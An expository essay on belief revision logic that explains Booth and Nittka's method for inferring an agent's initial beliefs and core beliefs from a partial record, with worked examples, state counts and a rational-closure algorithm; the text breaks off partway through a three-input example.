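# Why an agent's behaviour has many explanations, and what can be concluded from one of them

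## An agent, an observer and a record of beliefs

Reconstructing an agent's epistemic state means trying to infer what the agent believed at the start and how ready it was to change its mind. The observer knows some of what the agent heard and some of what it then believed. The agent may be a person or a program. Different starting points can lead to the same visible responses, so an observer who finds a starting point that fits has not necessarily found the right one. The most exact treatment of this problem comes from belief revision theory, the branch of logic that studies how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives, and in particular from work that the logicians Richard Booth and Alexander Nittka published between 2005 and 2008.

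Belief revision theorists usually work in the opposite direction, taking the agent's initial state as given, adding a piece of information, and asking what the agent ought to believe next. Their standard model, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the model and its descendants still form the core of the field. In *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents’ Beliefs from Observations*, Nittka and Booth (2008) ask what the agent does believe, sensibly or not, when its initial state is unknown. They still use the older theory, but as an assumption about the agent. The observer supposes that the agent revises its beliefs by a particular rule, then uses that rule to work backwards to the initial state.

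### The observer's questions

In *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005), Booth and Nittka give the observer three questions to answer: what the agent believed immediately before the record began, what else it believed during the record besides what the observer noted, and what it will believe after the next thing it hears.

*Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, a 2005 article by Booth and Nittka, takes its everyday case from dialogue between a person and a machine. Suppose a travel program tells a passenger that the 9:40 train is not running, and she answers that she will miss her connection, which the program never mentioned. To be useful from then on, the program needs some idea of what she believed before it spoke, and of what she will believe if it has to correct itself. Its statements are the revision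 inputs, meaning statements that the agent receives and may accept or reject, and her replies are evidence of what she believed after each one. Her questions are evidence too. If she asks whether the 10:10 is running, and is sincere, she has shown that she believes neither that it is nor that it isn't, as Booth and Nittka point out for such cases. The article also mentions court cases, where guilt can depend on who knew what and when.

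### Formulas and worlds

In the theory, beliefs and inputs are formulas of propositional logic. Variables such as p, q and r stand for simple statements that are either true or false. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. A world is an assignment of true or false to every variable, so two variables give four worlds.

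A formula is consistent if it is true in at least one world. A formula α entails β, written α ⊢ β, if β is true in every world where α is true. We then also call β a logical consequence of α. The sign ⊤ stands for a formula that is true in every world, and ⊥ for one that is true in none. A single formula can represent everything an agent believes, because the agent also believes whatever the formula entails. For example, an agent whose beliefs are p ∧ q also believes p, q and p ∨ q.

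### How the agent forms its beliefs

The observer needs to know the agent's rule for revising beliefs before running it in reverse. Booth and Nittka took theirs from *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth 2005). The AGM postulate "success" requires an agent to believe every input it receives. Booth's counterexample is a six-year-old who comes home and says he had lunch at school with King Gustav. His parent doesn't believe him, and it would be odd to call the parent irrational. Booth therefore gave the agent core beliefs, and the agent rejects any ordinary input that contradicts them. He also studied a special kind of input that can change the core beliefs, but they stay fixed in his work with Nittka.

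An epistemic state is then a pair [ρ, ▲]. The first part, ρ, is a sequence of formulas, the inputs the agent has received so far with the oldest on the left. The second part, ▲, is a single formula, the core belief. When a new input φ arrives, the agent simply puts it at the end of the sequence:

[ρ, ▲] ∗ φ = [ρ · φ, ▲]

The dot joins sequences. The agent appends φ whether or not it is going to believe it, and deletes nothing. All the real work happens when the agent calculates what it believes from the sequence and the core, using a function f with this definition:

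- f(β₁) = β₁
- f(βₖ, …, β₁) = βₖ ∧ f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), if that conjunction is consistent
- f(βₖ, …, β₁) = f(βₖ₋₁, …, β₁), if it is not

The agent's beliefs in the state [ρ, ▲] are the logical consequences of f(ρ · ▲). The calculation starts with the core, ▲, because it is at the right-hand end. It then goes through the inputs from newest to oldest, adding each formula that is consistent with everything collected so far and skipping any that is not.

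It follows that the agent always believes its core and, if the core is consistent, believes a new input exactly when that input is consistent with the core. Newer inputs take priority over older ones, which amounts to treating recent information as more reliable, and Nittka and Booth admit that this is "highly debatable". But if the agent hears λ₁ and then λ₂, and the two are consistent together with the core, it still believes λ₁ afterwards. The agent can also regain a belief it has given up. Suppose an agent with the core ⊤, which blocks nothing, hears r, then q → ¬r, then q. It now believes q and has given up r. If it next hears ¬q, it no longer has a reason to reject r, and since r is still in the sequence, the agent believes it again.

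Nittka and Booth work through a small example in which an agent has the core ¬p. The agent starts with an empty sequence and receives q, then q → p, then p.

| Input | Sequence ρ afterwards | Calculation, starting from ¬p | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | nothing to add | ¬p |
| q | (q) | add q | q ∧ ¬p |
| q → p | (q, q → p) | add q → p, skip q | ¬q ∧ ¬p |
| p | (q, q → p, p) | skip p, add q → p, skip q | ¬q ∧ ¬p |

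When q → p arrives, the agent adds it because it is consistent with ¬p. Together, q → p and ¬p imply ¬q, so when the calculation gets back to the older input q, it leaves q out. The agent now believes ¬q, although it never received ¬q as an input. The next input, p, contradicts the core, so it joins the sequence but doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

The last column, read downwards, is the agent's belief trace: (¬p, q ∧ ¬p, ¬q ∧ ¬p, ¬q ∧ ¬p). In general, if an agent in the state [ρ, ▲] receives the inputs φ₁, …, φₙ, its belief trace is the sequence (Bel₀, Bel₁, …, Belₙ), where

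Bel₀ = f(ρ · ▲) and Belᵢ = f(ρ · (φ₁, …, φᵢ, ▲)) for each i from 1 to n.

### What the observer has

An observer of this agent would see the first column of the table and scraps of the last one. Booth and Nittka call such a record an observation and write it as a sequence of triples:

o = ⟨(φ₁, θ₁, D₁), …, (φₙ, θₙ, Dₙ)⟩

Here φᵢ is the i-th input, θᵢ is something the agent believed after receiving it, and Dᵢ is a finite set of formulas that the agent did not believe then. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's beliefs after the i-th input writes ⊤ for θᵢ, and one who knows of no formula the agent did not believe writes the empty set ∅ for Dᵢ. Not believing a formula is weaker than believing its negation. For example, the passenger who asks about the 10:10 believes neither "it is running" nor "it is not running", so the observer puts both into Dᵢ.

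The observer often cannot tell from such a record whether the agent accepted an input. The agent accepted φᵢ if θᵢ entails φᵢ, and did not accept it if θᵢ entails ¬φᵢ or if φᵢ entails some member of Dᵢ. In all other cases the record leaves the question open, and one aim of Nittka and Booth's method is to answer it.

They also lay down a fairly long list of simplifying assumptions. These are the ones that carry the most weight:

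- The world is static. Only the agent's beliefs change, and formulas from different moments are about the same facts. The inputs still arrive one at a time, which is essential, because the observer learns from the steps in between as well as from where the agent ends up.
- The agent is sincere. It may reveal only a part of what it believes, but it doesn't misreport that part.
- The observer knows the revision method. The agent uses the function f from beginning to end, and neither learns nor changes its strategy along the way.
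- The record contains every input that the agent received between the first and the last. In the words of Booth and Nittka, it is as if "we kept our eye on A the whole time", A being the agent.
- The observer is passive. It works with whatever comes along and does not choose inputs to draw the agent out.

Nittka and Booth also assume that the observer receives everything as ready-made formulas over a finite set of variables, and that the agent ignores who is speaking. They say that applications would have to drop or weaken many of the assumptions, and some of the inferences go wrong when the assumptions fail. The assumptions keep the number of unknowns small enough for exact results. Even when all of them hold, the observer can safely conclude rather little, so messy data is only part of the problem.

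### What counts as an explanation

With these assumptions in place, the only unknown is the agent's true initial state, the pair [ρ, ▲] it was really in when the observation began. A candidate for that state explains the observation o if it meets two conditions:

1. ▲ is consistent.
2. For every i from 1 to n, Belᵢ ⊢ θᵢ, and Belᵢ entails no member of Dᵢ.

An explanation of a record o is an initial state with a consistent core that would have produced everything in o. A core belief is an acceptable core for o if it belongs to at least one explanation of o.

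Booth and Nittka's 2005 article did not yet require the core to be consistent. Its records contained only beliefs, no non-beliefs, and ⊥ was allowed as a core. Every record therefore had an explanation of sorts, since an agent with the core ⊥ believes everything at every step. Booth and Nittka already called that explanation most unsatisfactory, and in 2008 they ruled it out, arguing that it is better to admit to having no explanation than to declare the agent inconsistent.

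Some records have no explanation. The simplest is probably ⟨(p, ⊤, {p, ¬p})⟩, where the agent hears p and afterwards believes neither p nor ¬p. The function f makes this impossible. When the calculation reaches p, either p is consistent with the formulas collected so far, and the agent believes p, or those formulas entail ¬p, and the agent believes ¬p. People often hear a claim and suspend judgement on it, but no state of the form [ρ, ▲] can reproduce this. So when the calculation yields no explanation for a record, the reason may be a limit of the agent model rather than a fault in the record.

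### The running example

The simplest record that is still instructive has a single entry:

o = ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩

After hearing p, the agent believed q. In the passenger example, p is "the 9:40 is not running" and q is "I will miss my connection". The observer has no information about what the agent did not believe.

One explanation is [(p → q), ⊤]. The passenger initially believes that if the 9:40 is not running she will miss her connection, and she has no core belief beyond what is true in every world. This explanation meets both conditions. The core ⊤ is consistent. After the input p, the calculation f(p → q, p, ⊤) starts from ⊤, adds p, and then adds p → q, which is consistent with p. The result is equivalent to p ∧ q, which entails q, as the record requires. D is empty, so nothing else needs checking.

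The state [(), ⊤], where the passenger starts with no opinions, fails because the calculation after the input gives only p, which does not entail q. Even [(p → q), ⊤] fails on some other records. It does not explain ⟨(p, ⊤, {q})⟩, in which the agent hears p and does not come to believe q. For a record with several entries, one initial state has to account for all of them together. [(p → q), ⊤] therefore does not explain ⟨(p, q, ∅), (q, r, ∅)⟩, because after both inputs it yields p ∧ q, which does not entail r. Replacing the core ⊤ with r gives a state that does explain this longer record, since the agent then believes r throughout.

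An observer who adopts the explanation [(p → q), ⊤] can answer all three questions. The explanation's belief trace is (p → q, p ∧ q), so the passenger believed p → q and nothing stronger before the program spoke. Afterwards she believed both p and q. This means she accepted the input, which the record alone could not establish. Suppose the program now corrects itself and tells her ¬p, meaning that the 9:40 is running and was all along. The calculation f(p → q, p, ¬p, ⊤) takes in ¬p, skips p, and adds p → q, which changes nothing because it is true whenever p is false. On this account, the passenger ends up believing ¬p and has no view on whether she will make her connection.

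Each of these answers depends on [(p → q), ⊤] being the state she was really in. This state explains the record, but that does not establish that she was in it, because any record that has an explanation has more than one.

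## Why there are infinitely many explanations

Nittka and Booth point out that a record with one explanation has infinitely many. If [ρ, ▲] explains a record, we can put ⊤ at the far left of ρ, as though the agent's first input had been a tautology. The calculation of f reaches ⊤ last and adds it, which changes nothing. The new state therefore has the same beliefs as the old one after every input, so it also explains the record, and we can keep adding copies of ⊤ without limit. Booth and Nittka write one explanation of ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩ both as [(p → q), ⊤] and as [(⊤, p → q), ⊤].

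An infinity that comes from padding matters less to an observer than how many explanations remain without it, and whether the differences between them would ever show in the agent's behaviour.

Other records have no explanation, like that of the agent who hears p and suspends judgement. Booth and Nittka give a second example, ⟨(p, ¬p, ∅), (¬p, p, ∅)⟩, where the agent believes the opposite of whatever it has just heard. To believe ¬p straight after hearing p, the agent must have rejected p, which it does only if its core entails ¬p. By the same argument, the second entry requires a core that entails p. A core that entails both is inconsistent, so no explanation exists.

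Whether a record has an explanation also depends on the revision rule. *Revision by History* (Liberatore 2015) poses the same backward problem for four other rules, using records that contain the agent's complete beliefs after each input. In one example, with the letters renamed p, q and r, an agent starts out believing only p, accepts q and then r, and finally hears ¬p and believes only ¬p. No state [ρ, ▲] can produce this, because f always leaves the agent believing either each input it has received or that input's negation, and this agent ends up believing neither r nor ¬r. An agent that uses natural revision can behave this way, because natural revision moves only the most plausible worlds in which the input is true to the top and leaves the rest of the order alone. Here p is true in all the worlds that q and r move, so the order of the worlds where p is false doesn't change.

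### From a history to a ranking of worlds

Which differences between explanations are padding depends on how f treats the initial sequence ρ. Before reaching ρ, f merges the core and all the inputs since the start into a single formula λ. As Booth and Nittka show, any series of inputs therefore has the same effect on the agent's beliefs as some single input. Next, f takes the worlds in which λ is true and goes through ρ, newest formula first. At each formula it discards the worlds where that formula is false, unless no world would be left.

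The worlds that survive are the ones ranked highest. One world ranks above another if it makes true the newest formula in ρ that is true in only one of them. If there is no such formula, the two worlds tie. When p and q are the only variables, a conjunction such as p ∧ ¬q describes exactly one world, so it can serve as that world's name. For example, the sequence (p → q) ranks p ∧ ¬q below the other three worlds, which tie. The sequence (q, p) ranks the worlds p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q, ¬p ∧ ¬q, from highest to lowest.

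So an initial state affects the agent's beliefs only through which worlds its core allows and how it ranks them, ties included. A difference in either will show up for some input. If one state allows a world and the other doesn't, the agent will accept an input that is true only in that world if it starts in the first state, and reject it if it starts in the second. If both states allow two worlds but rank them differently, an input that is true in just those two worlds leads to different beliefs. Two states therefore behave alike for ever exactly when they allow the same worlds and rank them the same way.

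### Past inputs that make no difference

Lexicographic revision, one of the most studied rules in the field, produces this same ranking. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) shows that histories of lexicographic revisions can produce every possible ranking. Different histories can also produce the same ranking. The sequence (q, p) gives the same ranking as (¬p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, p ∧ q), which lists the four worlds from worst to best.

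*Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) gives an exact condition for when the oldest input in a history can be dropped without changing the ranking. The condition uses all the conjunctions that contain every newer input, each either as it stands or negated. The oldest input is redundant if and only if it is equivalent to a disjunction of some of these conjunctions, or is contradictory, which is the disjunction of none of them.

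*Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (Liberatore, 2025) describes this more visually. The newer inputs divide the worlds into groups, and two worlds are in the same group if every newer input has the same truth value in both. The newer inputs settle the order between worlds in different groups, so the oldest input can only break ties within a group. It therefore matters only if it is true in some worlds of a group and false in others in the same group.

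In a history of two inputs, the older one is redundant in four cases: when it is a contradiction, a tautology, equivalent to the newer one, or equivalent to the newer one's negation. An agent that heard p and then ¬p is therefore in the same state as one that heard only ¬p.

An older input is not always redundant when a newer one implies it. Compare the histories (p ∨ q, p) and (p). Both agents believe p. If they now hear ¬p, the agent with the longer history combines it with p ∨ q and concludes q, while the other has no opinion about q. An input can also be redundant when no newer one implies it. In a language with only the variables p and q, once an agent has heard both p and q, every group consists of a single world, so nothing it heard earlier makes any difference.

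Liberatore also proves that a redundant input stays redundant whatever the agent hears later, so the observer can treat the longer and the shorter history as one explanation. His agents have no core beliefs. If an agent has the core ▲, we need to check only the worlds that ▲ allows, which can make more inputs redundant. For instance, a past input p is redundant if the core is already p.

Liberatore shows that deciding whether an input is redundant is coNP-complete even for two inputs, so no known method is fast in every case, although modern solvers often handle large instances. A later paper by Liberatore proves that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the check is harder still if the agent mixes several revision rules in one history.

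### Explanations that really differ

If we leave out rewordings and redundant inputs, any two remaining explanations imply different beliefs for the agent after some possible input, though that input may not be in the record. Booth and Nittka compare [(p → q), ⊤] with [(p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, p → q), ⊤]. Both explain the passenger's record ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩ and imply the belief trace (p → q, p ∧ q).

Let r mean "the connecting train is late". Suppose the program now tells her p ∧ ¬q, meaning that the 9:40 is not running but she will make her connection anyway. In the first state, she believes this and nothing more. In the second state, she also has the old input p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, which f skipped until now, so she concludes that the connecting train is late. Even an observer with a full list of her beliefs before and after the first message could not have told the two states apart.

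Other explanations differ on what the agent believed during the record. The state [(q), ⊤] also explains ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩, but its trace is (q, p ∧ q), so the passenger expected to miss her connection before the program told her anything. Traces can also start with the same belief and differ later. The record ⟨(p, ⊤, ∅)⟩ contains an input and no information about the response. Nittka and Booth mention two states that explain it, [(¬p), ⊤] and [(p ∧ q, ¬p), ⊤], which both start from the belief ¬p. After the input p, the first gives p and the second gives p ∧ q.

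The core belief can differ too. The state [(), q] has the same trace as [(q), ⊤] on the passenger's record, but if the program sends her the message ¬q, she rejects it in the first state and accepts it in the second. A different core can even change whether she believed the program's original message. In the state [(q), ¬p], she is certain that the 9:40 is running and rejects that message, but she expects to miss her connection for some other reason, so her reply is still that she will miss it.

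More complete records don't necessarily settle the core. Nittka and Booth consider the record

⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, p ∧ q, ∅), (r, p ∧ q ∧ r, ∅)⟩

and suppose that each entry gives everything the agent believed at that point. Both [(), ⊤] and [(), p] still explain it, so the observer can't say whether the agent would accept ¬p. The core may also concern something that never came up. For the record ⟨(p, q, ∅), (q, r, ∅)⟩, their list of explanations includes [(¬p, q, r), s], where s appears nowhere in the record. With an unlimited supply of new variables, there would be infinitely many explanations that really differ. With a finite set of variables, as the theory assumes, there are only finitely many.

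### Counting the states

The following calculation was made for this report. It covers a language with two variables, p and q, and counts states that behave alike as one. Each state consists of the one or more worlds its core allows and a ranking of those worlds.

A single world has 1 ranking. Two worlds have 3, since either can be on top or they can tie. Three worlds have 13: one with a single level, six with two levels and six with three. Four worlds have 75, made up of 1, 14, 36 and 24 for one to four levels. There are 4 cores that allow one world, 6 that allow two, 4 that allow three, and 1 that allows all four. The total is

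4·1 + 6·3 + 4·13 + 1·75 = 149.

We can check this by ranking all four worlds and then deciding whether the core excludes the worlds on the bottom level or they are merely the least plausible. There are 75 rankings if ties are allowed, so this gives 2·75 = 150 possibilities. One of them puts all four worlds on a single level and excludes them all, which would make the core inconsistent, so 149 remain.

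If the passenger, whose record is ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩, rejected p, then her core allows no world where p is true, and she must have believed q all along. Two states fit this case. Either the core allows only ¬p ∧ q, or it allows both ¬p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ ¬q and she ranks the first higher.

If she accepted p, the core must allow p ∧ q, and either the core must exclude p ∧ ¬q or the ranking must place it below p ∧ q. If the core excludes p ∧ ¬q, it may allow neither, one or both of the two worlds where p is false, and any ranking of the allowed worlds works. This gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 13 = 20 states.

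Suppose instead that the core allows p ∧ ¬q, so that p ∧ q must rank above it. If these are the only two worlds, there is 1 such ranking. A third world can be either of the two where p is false. Each choice gives 5 rankings, because p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬q tie in 3 of the 13 possible rankings and p ∧ q is higher in half of the other 10. With all four worlds, the two tie in 13 of the 75 possible rankings, which leaves (75 − 13)/2 = 31. This case therefore has 1 + 5 + 5 + 31 = 42 states. Altogether, 62 states accept p and 2 reject it, for a total of 64.

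| Worlds the core allows | Cores | Rankings per core | States | States that explain ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 52 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 75 | 75 | 31 |
| Total | 15 | | 149 | 64 |

So the infinitely many explanations reduce to 64, which is still a lot for one input and one reply. With three variables, there are eight worlds and 545,835 rankings of them, and the same shortcut gives 2·545,835 − 1 = 1,091,669 states. Liberatore notes that the number of rankings is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so he looks for conditions that can be checked on the record without searching through the rankings.

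In a fixed language, occasionally only one state fits a record. If an agent hears ¬(p ∧ q) and still believes p ∧ q, its core must be p ∧ q, and only one of the 149 states has that core. That state can still be written in infinitely many ways, so this doesn't contradict Nittka and Booth.

### Which differences affect predictions

Some questions don't depend on every difference among the 64 states. If the observer only wants to know what the passenger believed before and after the program's message, there are eight possible answers, because the states have only eight different belief traces. In one, she rejected the message and believed ¬p ∧ q throughout. In the other seven, she accepted it and believed p ∧ q afterwards. These seven differ in her initial beliefs, which correspond to the seven nonempty sets of worlds in which p → q is true.

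After the message, many differences between the possible initial rankings no longer affect what she will believe next. If she accepted p, every world where p is true now ranks above every world where it is false, whatever their order was at the start. Ten cores are acceptable for this record. For eight of them, only one ranking is possible after the input p. The other two allow p ∧ q and both worlds where p is false, but only one of them also allows p ∧ ¬q. With either of these two cores, ¬p ∧ q may rank above, below or level with ¬p ∧ ¬q, so there are 8 + 2·3 = 14 states she could be in now.

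These 14 states differ on quite basic points. Suppose the program corrects itself and tells her ¬p. Under 30 of the 64 explanations she believes she will miss her connection, under 26 she believes she will make it, and under 8, including [(p → q), ⊤], she has no view. If we count her 14 possible current states instead, the split is 8, 4 and 2. The proportions depend on what we count, so we can't simply read them as probabilities.

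Suppose the program gives her q instead. She has now received both p and q, which together separate all four worlds, so her whole initial sequence has become redundant. Only the core now matters, and the 64 explanations reduce to ten possibilities, one for each acceptable core. Further ordinary inputs can't make a difference in the core irrelevant, because however many she receives, she will still accept an input that is true in only one world if her core allows that world, and reject it if it doesn't.

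## How the rational explanation is chosen

An observer who wants a single answer to each question about the passenger has to pick one of the 64 states that fit her record. Booth and Nittka pick the one that ascribes no more belief to the agent than the record requires, and call it the rational explanation. The passenger's record requires only that she believed q once she had heard p. Her reply would also make sense if she had expected to miss her connection all along, but the rational explanation leaves out that earlier expectation because the record doesn't require it.

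Both parts of a state, the core ▲ and the sequence ρ, contribute beliefs, so "no more than required" needs an exact meaning for each. Booth and Nittka first hold the core fixed and look for the best sequence to go with it, then look for the best core.

### From a record to conditional beliefs

The entries of a record describe different epistemic states, because the agent's state changes with every input. To get information about the initial state alone, Nittka and Booth replace the first i inputs with the one combined input that has the same effect:

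λᵢ = f(φ₁, …, φᵢ, ▲)

Then Belᵢ = f(ρ · λᵢ). So if the agent believed θᵢ after i inputs, it already had the conditional belief λᵢ ⇒ θᵢ at the start, meaning that it would believe θᵢ on learning λᵢ. For each formula δ in Dᵢ, the agent lacked the conditional belief λᵢ ⇒ δ, which is written λᵢ ⇏ δ. The whole record becomes a list of positive and negative conditionals about a single initial state.

The conditional λ ⇒ χ differs from the formula λ → χ. If λ → χ is true, then χ is true whenever λ is, whatever else is true. A conditional belief can fail when something else is added to λ. Booth and Paris, in *A note on the rational closure of knowledge bases*, give the example of someone who believes that a cake with butter in it normally tastes good, but doesn't believe this of a cake with butter and paraffin. λ ⇏ δ is weaker than λ ⇒ ¬δ, just as not believing a formula is weaker than believing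 its negation.

The observer must assume a core to draw up the list. For example, if an agent hears p and then q, the combined input is p ∧ q when the core is ⊤. When the core is ¬p ∨ ¬q, the calculation adds q, which together with the core rules out p, so the combined input is ¬p ∧ q.

### Rational closure

The list leaves most conditionals undecided. For the passenger, with the core ⊤, it contains only p ⇒ q. It does not determine whether she would also believe q if she learned p ∧ r, where r again means that the connecting train is late.

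The observer has to go beyond the conditionals that hold in every state that fits the list, because Booth and Paris show with this same list that those conditionals alone describe no possible agent. They include p ⇒ q but neither p ∧ r ⇒ q nor p ⇒ ¬r, which fail in different states. If an agent believes q on learning p and does not also come to believe ¬r, then r is consistent with what it believes. So if it learns p ∧ r instead, it adds r and keeps q. The general rule, called rational monotonicity, is that an agent that has θ ⇒ φ and lacks θ ⇒ ¬ψ also has θ ∧ ψ ⇒ φ. Every state [ρ, ▲] obeys this rule for inputs that the core allows, but the set of conditionals common to all the states does not.

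Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor developed a way of doing this, called rational closure, for lists of positive conditionals. Their main paper on it appeared in 1992, and in 1998 Booth and Paris extended the method to lists that also contain negative conditionals. Rational closure ranks worlds by plausibility, giving each world the highest position it has in any ranking that satisfies the list. Booth and Paris prove that the resulting ranking also satisfies the list if the list is consistent.

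For the passenger, p ⇒ q requires q to be true in the best worlds where p is true. Every world where p → q is true can therefore be at the top, and the worlds where p is true and q is false go one level down. In this ranking p ∧ r ⇒ q holds, because p and r are both true in some of the top worlds, and q is true in all of those.

The argument for this choice comes from Lehmann and Magidor's definition, and Booth and Paris present it as a dispute. Someone who prefers another ranking may object that the chosen one satisfies p ∧ r ⇒ q, which nothing on the list supports. Suppose the rival ranking has p ∧ q ∧ ¬r at the top and p ∧ ¬q ∧ r below it. It satisfies p ⇒ q and avoids p ∧ r ⇒ q, but it does so by satisfying p ⇒ ¬r, which nothing on the list supports either. It also ranks p as more plausible than p ∧ r, so its unsupported conditional concerns the case it ranks as more normal. A defender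 of rational closure can reply in this way to every rival ranking that satisfies the list. By the definition, each rival also has some unsupported conditional that its own defender cannot defend in this way.

Logicians have proposed other closures. Booth and Varzinczak, in *On the disjunctive rational closure of a conditional knowledge base* (2025), call the question of which conditionals should follow from a list one of the most widely investigated decision problems in symbolic AI. *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (2019) compares rational closure with two stronger closures, multipreference and lexicographic. Suppose that typical As are Ps and typical Bs are not. For typical things that are both A and B, lexicographic closure may conclude P or ¬P, depending on how the conditionals are written. Multipreference closure concludes neither, so rational closure, which is weaker still,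 doesn't either. This weakness is an advantage for an observer who wants to assume little.

### Turning the list into a sequence

The agent's initial state contains a sequence of formulas, so the ranking has to take that form. Booth and Nittka use this procedure:

1. Write each positive conditional λ ⇒ χ on the list as the formula λ → χ, and collect these formulas in a set U₀.
2. Check the negative conditionals. If U₀ together with λ entails χ for some λ ⇏ χ, add ¬λ to U₀. Repeat this until there is nothing more to add.
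3. Make a shorter list of the conditionals, positive or negative, whose λ now contradicts U₀.
4. Build U₁ from the shorter list in the same way, then U₂, and so on until the list stops shrinking.

Let αᵢ be the conjunction of the formulas in Uᵢ, or ⊤ if there are none, and let αₘ be the last one. The sequence is (αₘ, …, α₀), and each formula entails the one to its left. When the agent learns some λ, the calculation of f starts with the strongest formula, α₀, and moves left until it reaches one that is consistent with λ. The formulas further left then add nothing. α₀ can therefore cover the ordinary cases while α₁ and the rest cover the exceptions.

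The last formula, αₘ, also shows whether the assumed core is acceptable. If the core is consistent and αₘ is a tautology, the sequence and the core together explain the record. If αₘ is not a tautology, no sequence will work with that core. The conditionals could then hold only for an agent that forms contradictory beliefs on learning ¬αₘ, but ¬αₘ is consistent, and f never produces a contradiction from a consistent input.

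For the passenger and the core ⊤, U₀ contains only p → q. This is consistent with p, so the shorter list is empty and α₁ is ⊤. The sequence is (⊤, p → q), and the core ⊤ is acceptable.

### The weakest acceptable core

Booth and Nittka want the core to be as weak as possible too. They prove that if ▲₁ and ▲₂ are acceptable for a record, so is ▲₁ ∨ ▲₂. This means that any record with an acceptable core has a weakest one.

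The proof combines two explanations, [ρ₁, ▲₁] and [ρ₂, ▲₂], into one state with core ▲₁ ∨ ▲₂. From left to right, its sequence contains the formulas β of ρ₂, each rewritten as ¬▲₁ → β, then the formulas β of ρ₁, each rewritten as ▲₁ → β, and finally ▲₁, the newest formula. After merging the inputs with the core, the calculation reaches ▲₁. If it can add ▲₁, the formulas from ρ₂ become trivially true and those from ρ₁ work as before, so the agent has exactly the beliefs it would have had in [ρ₁, ▲₁]. If it can't, ▲₁ is false in all the remaining worlds, which leaves ▲₂, and the agent has the beliefs it would have had in [ρ₂, ▲₂]. The combined agent may switch between these patterns from one input to the next, but at each step its beliefs are those of an agent that fits the record, so it fits the record too.

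In a finite language, the observer can join all the acceptable cores with "or". The result, written ▲∨(o), is acceptable if any core is, and every acceptable core entails it, including the core of the true initial state. The agent will therefore reject any input that contradicts ▲∨(o). If the observer chose a stronger core, the agent might accept an input that the observer expected it to reject.

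Booth and Nittka also give a characterisation of ▲∨(o). Suppose some method assigns a formula to every record, and consider four properties it might have:

- **Acceptability:** if the record has an acceptable core, the method returns one.
- **Consistency:** if the method returns a consistent formula, the record has an acceptable core.
- **Right monotony:** adding later entries to the record can only make the returned formula stronger or leave it the same.
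- **Left monotony:** adding earlier entries has the same effect.

The function ▲∨ has all four. Conversely, any method that has acceptability, consistency and either form of monotony must return ▲∨(o) for every record.

A method that satisfies acceptability and right monotony must return the weakest core φ. Suppose that for some record it returns an acceptable core ψ that φ does not entail. Add the entry (¬ψ, ¬ψ, ∅), in which the agent hears ¬ψ and believes it. An agent with the core φ can do this, so the longer record has an explanation, and by acceptability the method must return a suitable core for it. By right monotony that core entails ψ, so an agent with it could not believe ¬ψ without contradiction. Any core stronger than φ is therefore a guess that later evidence could refute.

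Monotony covers entries added at either end of the record, but not in the middle. From the record ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩ we get the core q → ¬p, since nothing else could have made the agent give up p on hearing q. If the agent also heard and believed ¬p between the two inputs, hearing ¬p is a simpler reason for its final belief, and the weakest core is ⊤.

### The algorithm

It would be impractical to find ▲∨(o) by listing every acceptable core. The algorithm starts from the weakest core there is and strengthens it only when forced:

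1. Set ▲ to ⊤.
2. Translate the record into conditionals using ▲, and build the sequence (αₘ, …, α₀).
3. If αₘ is not a tautology, replace ▲ with ▲ ∧ αₘ and go back to step 2.
4. If αₘ is a tautology, stop. Return [(αₘ, …, α₀), ▲] if ▲ is consistent, and "no explanation" if it is not.

Each failed pass makes the core strictly stronger, so the process must end if the language is finite. Booth and Nittka prove that every acceptable core entails each αₘ the algorithm adds, so the algorithm's core is never stronger than any acceptable core. If the algorithm stops at a consistent core, that core is therefore the weakest acceptable one.

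For the passenger's record ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩, one pass is enough. The rational explanation is [(⊤, p → q), ⊤], the padded form of [(p → q), ⊤]. Suppose she now hears from the program that ¬(p ∧ q), so at least one of the two statements is false. The rational explanation implies that she will keep p and give up q, because she heard p directly but believed q only on the basis of p → q, which is older.

A record in which the agent rejects an input needs a second pass. For example, in ⟨(p, ¬p, ∅)⟩, the agent hears p and believes ¬p. With the core ⊤, the list is p ⇒ ¬p, and the corresponding formula is equivalent to ¬p. Because that formula contradicts p, the conditional never leaves the list, and ¬p becomes the new core. In the second pass, the combined input is ¬p and the list is ¬p ⇒ ¬p, which produces only tautologies. The rational explanation is therefore an agent with the core ¬p and no other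 opinions.

If we add the entry (¬p, p, ∅), the first pass gives both ¬p and p. The core becomes ⊥, and the algorithm reports that there is no explanation.

### A record with three inputs

Booth and Nittka's longest worked example is

o = ⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, {s}), (r, ¬q, ∅)⟩.

Suppose an agent wonders where its colleague Anna is. Let p mean that her car is in the office car park, q that she is abroad this week, r that a neighbour saw her in town this morning, and s that she is at work. The agent first hears about the car and believes that Anna is at work. It then hears that she is abroad and no longer believes that she is at work. Finally, it hears that the neighbour saw her and believes that she is not abroad after all.

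The algorithm makes three passes:

| Pass | Core | Combined inputs λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ | Last formula αₘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ | p; p ∧ q; p ∧ q ∧ r | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r |
| 2 | ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r | p ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r); p ∧ q ∧ ¬r; ¬p ∧ q ∧ r | p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r |
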